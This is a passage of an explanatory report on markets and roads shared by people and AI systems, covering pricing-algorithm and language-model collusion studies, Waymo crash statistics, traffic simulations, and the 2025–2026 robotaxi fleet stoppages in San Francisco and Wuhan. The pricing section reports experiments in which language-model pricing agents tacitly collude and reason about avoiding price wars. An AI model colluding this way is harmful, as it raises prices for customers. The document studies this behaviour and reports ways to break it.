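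*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) has data on which program each Swedish station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations used AI, this is mostly evidence about single adopters, and it does not contradict the German finding about markets where every station adopted.

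Friberg also found that algorithms, most of them simple and rule-based, responded to price cuts faster than people did. So the human seller in a mixed German market may have protected drivers just by being slow. The algorithm could win customers with a price cut before the person reacted, which made the cut worthwhile. If so, a program that could match rivals' cuts only once a day would protect drivers equally well.

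In March 2026 the German economics ministry proposed letting stations raise prices only once a day but cut them as often as they liked (Siemroth, 2026). Under this rule, programs could still match every cut at once. The rule might even make stations more reluctant to cut, because a station whose cut had been matched would have to wait before raising its price again.

### People and algorithms in laboratory markets

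In laboratory markets, researchers don't have to guess who uses an algorithm. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had 309 participants play in markets of three sellers, each of whom chose a high or a low price. In half the sessions, a program replaced one of the three. It chose the high price in the first round, and after that its probability of choosing the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had chosen it in the previous round.

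When nobody knew whether a program was present, sellers in markets with the program chose the high price 51% of the time by the third game, compared with 22% in all-human markets. When participants knew, the figures were 38% and 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With both conditions combined, the program clearly raised prices. Normann and Sternberg concluded that we cannot rely on people to discipline collusive algorithms. However, an earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect in markets with four sellers.

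Participants in all-human markets put the chance that a program was present at 58% on average, while those who faced one put it at 46%. Participants seem to have blamed failed cooperation on programs, which actually helped them cooperate.

Werner's experiment covered every mixture of people and algorithms in markets of two and three sellers. The algorithms had learned by trial and error in simulated markets, and the one that played against people no longer changed. The competitive price was 1, and a monopolist would charge 4. The algorithm charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 in the previous round, or if everyone had charged 1. Otherwise it almost always charged 1, so a single round of punishment could restore the high price. The table gives the average market price.

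| Market | No algorithms | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

The markets with two sellers match the German pattern, since one algorithm made no significant difference to prices and two brought them close to the monopoly level. With three sellers, however, prices were as high with one person and two algorithms as in the fully automated markets. The gap between 2.48 and 2.26 is not statistically significant.

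After a round in which everyone charges 1, both algorithms go back to 4. A human seller who then charges 3 earns 180 in that round and 20 in the round of punishment that follows. Repeating this earns an average of 100 per round, compared with 80 for cooperating by charging 4. Werner estimates that 29% of people in this position used the first strategy and 48% used the second. Customers paid an average of 2 under the first strategy and 4 under the second, so their protection from high prices depended on who the human seller was. Against a single algorithm, the first strategy earns an average of 105 per round and cooperation earns 120, and 61% of people cooperated.

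In Werner's experiment, prices were lowest when two human sellers competed with one algorithm, although the same mixture had raised prices in Normann and Sternberg's experiment. The results probably differed because the programs did. Normann and Sternberg's program returned to the high price half the time if just one of the two people had chosen it. Werner's returned to it only when all three sellers agreed, which the two people rarely managed, so prices stayed low.

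Experience weakens this kind of protection, and petrol station managers have had years to learn how rivals respond to price cuts. In Werner's markets of three people, prices rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when they were no lower than the algorithms' prices. In markets of two, people's prices stayed well below the algorithms' even after practice, at 2.84.

The comparison has a weakness, because the algorithms in the fully automated markets had trained against each other, while the one that played against people had not trained against them. Werner also tested more complicated algorithms, which punished for longer and could not be exploited. In markets with one person and two of these algorithms, prices were lower than with the simple algorithm, probably because people could not work out what the programs were doing, which made it harder to collude with them.

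Prices may be lower if people can decide when to use the algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann and colleagues gave participants a program that was more collusive than people when it played against itself. Some participants could hand over their pricing completely, and others received suggestions that they could override. According to an earlier version of the paper, participants delegated between 45% and 86% of the time, and more often when they could override the program. Prices in both groups ended up lower than in markets where people had no program. This is the best laboratory evidence for keeping people involved in pricing, but it comes from participants who could change individual prices, not from supervisors watching from outside.

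*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical study, helps explain which human sellers limit prices. In its model, AI agents plan for the long run, while people follow a "no-regret" rule, which means that over time they do at least as well as they would have done with any fixed price, taking their rivals' past prices as given. Such a seller looks back at rounds in which everyone charged 4, sees that 3 would have won every customer, and starts to undercut. This breaks collusion because the seller ignores that rivals might punish a lower price. The 61% in Werner's experiment who cooperated with the algorithm had learned to take punishment into account.

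### Language models that set prices

The programs in Germany and in Werner's laboratory needed long training, but a language model may need only an instruction to maximise profit. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) compared several models with people in the same experiment, where each seller picked a pricing rule from a fixed set. In the basic version, the Llama model produced lower prices than people, but more advanced models produced significantly higher ones. GLM-5 with reasoning switched on reached the highest prices of any group, human or AI. Most of the models settled on a rule that starts with a high price and then copies the rival's price.

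Fear of punishment seems to drive this behaviour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's written reasoning and then reran the market from that point. Prices rose, but they fell when the researchers instead inserted thoughts about undercutting the rival. Researchers can't run this test on people, and its results are more direct evidence of tacit collusion than high prices alone.

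Language models do not always collude when they set prices. Keystone, a consultancy, ran eight two-seller markets with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found that the agents eventually lowered their prices to compete. The test was small, and the models are old.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mixed models from different companies and found that variety alone did not reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion weakened when agents differed in how much they valued future profits, but a difference in model size alone had little effect. Both findings make sense if variety matters only when it changes a seller's willingness to undercut. A seller that places less value on future profits is more willing to undercut, because it is less willing to give up a sale today to keep prices high next month.

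Mixing models changed who profited. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The more a model tended to raise prices, the less it earned, because it lost sales when it led prices upward. Normann and Sternberg saw the same with their program, whose owner earned less than the human rivals who benefited from its patience. A firm might therefore prefer a model that follows others, and a market full of followers could have trouble raising prices.

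Automated sellers can also be made to compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient agents cut their prices almost to cost when they were told to avoid collusion, even though they weren't told how. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, studied sellers that choose quantities and found prices up to 200% above the competitive level. Forcing a few dominant agents to choose whatever was most profitable against their rivals' current behaviour broke up the collusion.

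Sellers would lose profit by installing such rules, and the law gives them no reason to do so. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries collusion is illegal only if sellers communicate in some way, so sellers can legally buy a program that colludes without communicating. They suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. Such tests would be essential for language models, because nobody can read their pricing rule in the code.

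### When disagreement protects customers

One seller can end collusion by undercutting the others, because customers who can shop around need only one cheap seller. A group of sellers who decide independently is more likely to include one who undercuts than a group of copies that always decide alike.

This benefit comes from sellers disagreeing about whether to keep prices high. If they all try to keep prices high but make different mistakes about tomorrow's demand or the wholesale price, their prices only vary around the same high level. A driver who can compare stations saves a little by choosing a cheaper one, but a driver who is nearly out of petrol may have to pay a higher price. An inspector might mistake this variation for competition.

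Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, urge regulators to govern the diversity of systems that contain both people and machines. For prices, a better measure of that diversity is how long a station that cuts its price can keep its new customers before its rivals match it. The number of people or software companies is not a good measure, because Werner's lone human sellers often charged the high price too, and models from different companies colluded with each other.

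## Driverless cars among human drivers

Researchers now have good evidence on whether a driverless car crashes less often than a human driver. That evidence doesn't settle whether a road is safest when all its cars are driverless, because it comes from cars that shared the road with human drivers. No public city road network yet runs without human drivers, so the evidence on full automation comes from models.

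### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company and sister firm of Google, runs cars with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The figures include every crash of a given severity, whoever caused it.

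| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People outside the car benefited too. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer.

The estimated reduction in serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Crashes with any injury are more common, so their interval is narrower, about 79% to 85%. Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about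 two over the same distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The figures also leave out freeways.

### Outside checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. This 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, so the confidence interval runs from about 60% to 76%. For crashes with injuries, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

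The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin figure means little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance at the overall rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes are serious enough for a police report.

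Those judgments matter because operators of driverless cars must report even small scrapes, while police records omit many minor crashes between human drivers. The IIHS researchers considered only 22% of 736 crashes police-reportable, according to Carrier Management (2026), but they worked from the operators' written accounts, which can leave out important facts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model make similar judgments. Where the operator's form named a police agency, the model still classed 47% of the crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the written account did not mention the police.

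Even if the IIHS researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would still be 37% below the human rate. For the injury comparison, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%.

Another objection is that the cars were often empty, but this cannot explain most of their safety advantage. Jang found no passengers in 52% of the driverless cars that crashed, and estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Airbags open in empty cars too, though, and crashes that opened an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% rarer than in the human benchmark.

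Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in these cities, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap, but the drivers of recent models still include some who are drunk.

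Crash rates also exclude harm that involves no collision. For example, a driverless car that blocks an ambulance can harm the patient waiting for it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents, including cars that entered construction zones, got in the way of emergency crews or failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

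### Who hits whom

Every rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group do both equally often. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time it was struck (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The data cover all American operators, but most of them come from Waymo, and without Waymo the interval widens to between 0 and 0.45.

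In crashes at junctions and between cars travelling side by side, driverless cars were also more likely than human-driven cars to be standing still at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless cars had stopped before impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars in the same position. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were less likely to have stopped (52%, compared with 65% of human-driven cars).

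In the IIHS rates, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. This makes it less likely that the imbalance in rear-end crashes comes from driverless cars braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them.

The two IIHS figures allow a rough forecast for roads with more driverless cars. Suppose a driverless car hits the vehicle ahead 0.09 times as often as a person would, whatever that vehicle is, and other vehicles hit it 0.60 times as often, whoever is driving them. With an AI share a, the number of rear-end crashes compared with an all-human road is then

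(1 − 0.91a)(1 − 0.40a)

By this calculation, crashes fall to 44% of today's number when half the cars are driverless and to about 5% when all of them are. Each human driver replaced reduces crashes further, so the calculation implies that the roads are safest with no human drivers.

The calculation assumes, however, that driverless cars behave around each other as they do around human drivers. During the IIHS study, they drove only about one in every 4,400 miles on these roads, so they seldom met one another. The calculation also leaves out failures that affect many cars at once, such as the stoppages of whole robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan.

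### How a few steady cars smooth traffic

On a busy motorway, traffic can stop without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver slows a little, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake slightly harder, and the next driver brakes harder still. If each driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, a drop of 2 km/h grows to 13 km/h after 20 drivers and 56 km/h after 35, which is enough to stop a car in slow traffic. The resulting jam, known as stop-and-go traffic, moves backward along the road as cars leave its front and join its rear.

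An automated car can damp a traffic wave by keeping a steady speed and a longer gap, which absorbs changes in speed ahead. If one car in 20 is automated and each human driver enlarges a slowdown by 10%, the 19 human drivers between one automated car and the next enlarge it by a factor of 1.1¹⁹, or about 6.1. The wave dies out if each automated car passes on less than 1/6.1, or 16%, of the slowdown that reaches it. If one car in five is automated, each can pass on up to 68%.

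In 2018, Stern and colleagues demonstrated this effect with more than 20 cars on a circular track. Waves formed repeatedly although the track had no junctions and nobody changed lanes. When the researchers controlled the speed of a single car, the waves faded. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (Ciaramaglia, Goatin and Puppo, 2025) cites experimental evidence that an automated share of about 5% is enough to make the waves fade if the automated cars are evenly spaced. Uneven spacing leaves long stretches of human drivers, in which a small slowdown can become a full stop before it reaches an automated car.

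The researchers in those experiments used an outside controller to steady the traffic. In the model by Ciaramaglia and colleagues, automated cars steady it without one, because they look further ahead than people and react without delay.

A largely human population can therefore get much of this benefit from a few automated members, just as groups of people finished a network-colouring task faster with three bots among them. Variety among human drivers helps when they are choosing between two roads, but not when they are following one another, because a driver mostly needs the car ahead to be predictable.

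More automation could also fit more cars on the road. The highest flow in a lane is roughly

flow = v / (L + vT)

where v is the speed, L is the length of road that a stationary car takes up, and T is the time gap to the car ahead. At 30 metres per second, with L = 7 metres, cutting T from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds raises the flow from about 2,080 to 3,480 cars an hour. But the gain comes from driving closer together, which leaves less room for error.

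Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained simulated cars to balance flow against safety, comfort and fuel use. The simulated motorway's capacity was only about 7.5% higher with fully automated traffic than with all-human traffic. Predictions of very large gains usually depend on cars keeping very short gaps and reacting instantly.

### Simulations at different AI shares

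Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, simulated a four-way junction with traffic lights that adjusted to the traffic. They ran the simulation 20 times at each of six shares of AI-driven cars. The overall score combines delay, safety and equal treatment of human-driven and AI-driven cars, and a higher (less negative) score is better.

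| AI share | Total delay (seconds) | Safety violations | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3,381 | 5,540 | −344 |
| 20% | 2,931 | 5,025 | −384 |
| 40% | 3,207 | 4,817 | −472 |
| 60% | 3,088 | 4,931 | −342 |
| 80% | 3,172 | 4,990 | −425 |
| 100% | 3,307 | 5,417 | −414 |

Sekar and Nezamoddini conclude that performance improves up to an AI share of about 60% and then levels off. The table supports this only weakly. The score at 60% is barely better than with no automation, delay is lowest at 20%, and violations are lowest at 40%. Violations rise again under full automation, but the runs varied so much that the difference between 60% and 100% is only about 1.7 times its standard error. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for keeping some human drivers.

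They suggest that the rise occurs because fully automated traffic may coordinate too closely and behave in unexpected ways. AI commuters did something similar when they all changed roads together, but the simulation does not isolate the cause. Automation might also disadvantage human drivers, whose cars waited about 1.59 times as long as automated ones in the simulation, even though the controller's goals included treating them equally.

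A larger simulation, reported in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025), showed no levelling off. It modelled 14 junctions and about 7,900 vehicles. In the baseline network, the share of vehicles that collided fell steadily from 6.9% to 2.8% as the AI share rose from 20% to 80%. Fan did not test fully automated traffic, so the collision rate could still increase beyond an 80% AI share.

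The collision rates are also far too high to be realistic. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes, and no real city has crashes involving several percent of its cars in that time. Fan's results may indicate which arrangement is safer, but not how many crashes it would prevent.

Another weakness of these three simulations is that their human drivers follow a simple formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, warn that such formulas miss much of how real drivers vary and adapt. Simulated drivers never look at a phone, but they also never wave another car through or learn how robotaxis behave, so the simulations could make human drivers look better or worse than they are.

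### Junctions without traffic lights

Traffic lights make cars wait even when the crossing road is empty. If every car were automated, a computcould assign each one a time slot at the junction, so that cars from different directions could cross through gaps in each other's traffic. Human drivers cannot reliably time their arrival to a fraction of a second, and a driver who misses a slot may hit a car that has kept to its own.

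Such a junction needs almost every car to be automated. With even a few human drivers, it would need wide safety margins or a traffic light much of the time, which would remove most of its advantage. If ten cars are close enough to affect one another, the probability that all ten are automated is a¹⁰, where a is the share of cars driven by AI. That probability is 35% at a share of 90% and 90% at a share of 99%.

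Junctions with looser timing can work with far fewer automated cars. In Fan's simulation, automated cars approaching a junction without lights decided whether to stop or go, and human drivers behind a stopped car had to wait, so the automated cars in effect replaced the traffic lights. When 12 of the 14 junctions worked this way, 1.6% of vehicles collided when 20% were automated and 0.6% when 80% were, well below the baseline rates. If these results carry over to real streets, cities could remove some signals without banning human drivers, but they would have to give up the tightest timing.

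### How human drivers adapt

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drive along a simulated motorway four times, with automated trucks making up about 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other traffic. The researchers measured the share of following time that participants spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

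This share fell from 28.5% with the fewest trucks to 18.1% with the most. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to people keeping longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and spending more time behind trucks when there were more of them. The share of following time spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. Gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change significantly, so the presence of more trucks does not appear to have taught people to drive more carefully.

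A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the fall, but perhaps not all. Over the whole experiment, people kept short gaps for an average of 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks. If those percentages had stayed fixed, the change in which vehicles people followed would have lowered the overall share of time at short gaps by about six percentage points, out of a measured fall of about ten. The rest may come from slightly longer gaps behind both types of vehicle, but that change was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

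Longer gaps did not make the drivers safer by the study's more direct measure, which was how often they came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. This happened about three times per 100 km, whatever the share of trucks. Most of these close calls occurred when a driver quickly approached a slower vehicle near a ramp. Keeping a long gap during steady driving gives little protection in that situation.

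All the trucks in the experiment were automated, so people may have been reacting to their size. Chen and colleagues also cite studies on real roads in which people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars, and other simulator studies in which people shortened their gaps near automated vehicles. The direction of the effect on a real motorway is therefore uncertain, and planners should not count on automated vehicles to make the remaining human drivers more careful.

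### Taking advantage of cautious cars

People may also learn that a driverless car will give way. In 2018, Millard-Ball used game theory to study pedestrians at crossings. Suppose that stepping out at once saves a pedestrian time worth t, that a collision costs C, and that the approaching car fails to stop with probability p. Stepping out pays if

(1 − p)t > pC, or p < t/(t + C)

Pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver will stop, so most wait. If a driverless car always stops, they never need to wait. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could then cross with impunity, which might make cities more pleasant for walking but would delay the cars and their passengers.

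If pedestrians cannot tell driverless cars from human-driven ones, the risk of stepping out in front of a car depends on the mix. Suppose human drivers fail to stop with probability q and driverless cars always stop. At an AI share a, the risk that a car fails to stop is p = (1 − a)q. If q is 1 in 1,000 and a pedestrian accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, they will step out only when at least 90% of cars are driverless. Below that share, fear of being hit by a human driver keeps pedestrians from stepping out and delaying driverless cars. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, so pedestrians can step out in front of them at any AI share, and someone who gets used to doing so may misjudge a human driver.

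In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found evidence that people treat cooperative machines worse than cooperative people. They ran nine experiments with economic games in which a player could gain by letting a partner down. Participants expected machines to cooperate about as much as people would but took advantage of the machines' cooperation more often, so distrust does not explain their behaviour. However, the players risked only small sums, while someone who cuts in front of a car also risks injury.

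In crash records from real streets, other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. This is indirect evidence of how human drivers treat the cars, because regularly cutting in front of them or following them too closely should have made rear-end crashes more common. Any such behaviour has therefore not cancelled the benefit of the cars' steadier driving. Crash records don't measure how often a robotaxi loses time because someone has stepped or cut in front of it.

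Pedestrians also cannot assume that driverless cars will always stop. San Francisco residents have complained of close calls between the cars and pedestrians, schoolchildren and wheelchair users, according to Maxwell. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that its cars usually stop, but a person who steps out without looking is still taking a risk.

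## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Crash rates per mile are a good measure of harm when cars fail one at a time, but they are less useful when hundreds of driverless cars stop on the same evening. Waymo's robotaxis did this in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Three months later, many of the cars run in Wuhan by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, did the same. Most cars in both cities had human drivers, so each fleet was an automated monoculture inside a mixed population.

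### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Just over 800 of them entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco.

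Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant, a person who advises the car but doesn't steer it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the jams.

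Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That is about two stops for each car in the area, or one for every 4.4 dark traffic signals crossed, though some stops may have had other causes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, gives a similar figure for the number of stalled cars, but that cannot be right because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city. Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number in public, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

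People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor then called Waymo's chief executive, and the company took its cars off the streets.

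Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had handled the outage well at first but that delays had grown toward the evening. They said Waymo had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Outside experts at first suspected that the mobile network had failed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested instead that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have had no good way to handle more requests than its assistants could answer. Waymo's account supports Smith's second explanation. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, similarly told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software also contributed, because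 it made cars depend on human confirmation in a situation that a blackout creates for the whole fleet at once.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, 20 remote assistants take two minutes over each request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every four hours of driving, so the fleet sends about three requests a minute and cars hardly ever wait. During a blackout, each car needs help once every 40 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends 20 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer.

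| Time since the blackout began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 211 | 21 minutes |
| 1 hour | 311 | 31 minutes |
| 2 hours | 380 | 38 minutes |
| Many hours | 400 | 40 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests. If N is the number of cars, m the number of requests answered per minute and T the number of minutes a car drives between requests, then in the long run

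cars stopped = N − mT

or zero if mT is larger than N. Here that is 800 − 10 × 40 = 400, or half the fleet.

If each car needed help only once every 80 minutes, no lasting queue would form. A company can therefore go through many ordinary days, and some small power cuts, without discovering the problem. Waymo said that its confirmation procedure, which dated from its early days, had worked in smaller outages. Adding cars without hiring more assistants makes the problem worse. With 400 more cars in the example, the number moving would stay at 400, and the number stopped would double to 800.

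Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how that number compared with the size of the fleet, so nobody outside the company can check how close the assistants normally are to the limit of what they can handle.

Smith also points out that sorting requests poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire engine may wait behind hundreds that are in nobody's way. Some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked each other, so a car could get an answer and still be unable to move.

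Human drivers at the same dark junctions were caught in the jams too, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the blackout, and there is no count of long stops by human drivers to compare with the 1,593. But human drivers did not need an answer from anyone, and since each human-driven car brings its own decision-maker, adding more of them cannot cause a shortage of people to make decisions. A human driver can also move for an ambulance without calling an office.

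The assistants who supervised the cars were therefore a bottleneck, while human drivers made the system more resilient. The assistants' judgment may have been as good as the drivers', but there were too few assistants for the number of cars that needed them.

A car that can make the decision alone has the same advantage as a human driver, so this does not prove that a city needs human drivers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports a step in that direction: Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars need not contact an assistant at each dark traffic light. In the invented example, halving the number of requests would help as much as hiring another 20 assistants.

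### The Wuhan outage

Apollo Go's fleet stopped for a different reason. On 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a notice, the police said the cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, but passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured. They said the likely cause was a system failure and that they were still investigating.

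A traffic police officer said in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That would be about a tenth of the Wuhan fleet, which Caixin put at more than 1,000. The officer added that the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

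Caixin reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, and local media said some people spent nearly two hours in the cars. One passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and then got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Both accounts may be true, since support lines can become overloaded, as Waymo's did.

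In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not published the cause of the failure or explained its repairs. The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and stopped as a precaution. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents this as fact. It is plausible, and customer service told the first passenger that there was a network fault.

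If the explanation is right, the cars followed a rule to stop when they lost contact. That rule is sensible for a single car, which causes only a small obstruction, but dangerous for a fleet, because when 100 cars stop at once, some of them will be on fast roads, where drivers behind may not expect a stationary car.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which prevented companies from expanding their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. The report, carried in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Later reports support Bloomberg's account.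 In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again after several months. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

### One repair for every car

Defenders of large fleets can reply that engineers can fix a shared fault in every car at once. No one can do this with human drivers, because one driver who learns not to enter a flooded road does not teach the others.

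On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road it could not cross. That same day, Waymo changed how its fleet operated, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles. A robotaxi recall is often a software change, which the company can send out without bringing the cars to a garage.

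A company with a large fleet also finds rare faults sooner. If each car meets a particular hazard once in ten years, a fleet of 4,488 cars will meet it more than once a day. The company may then find a fault after only a few incidents, when it would otherwise have recurred for years.

In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls that each covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall was for a fault in which a car might stop for a police officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo had repaired the fault before filing the recall. The software update dated from 17 September, according to a Chinese news report, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面新闻, 2026).

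The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but California banned its driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering active work zones. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it stopped freeway trips nationwide.

Waymo had already tried to repair a very similar fault in June. It began updating its cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Sending the same software to every car is easy, but if the repair is inadequate, it leaves the whole fleet with the same flaw.

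An update can also introduce a fault. Some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defective software to a release on 20 August 2025. Waymo replaced it 11 weeks later, on 5 November. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but a software update can give a whole fleet the same fault at once.

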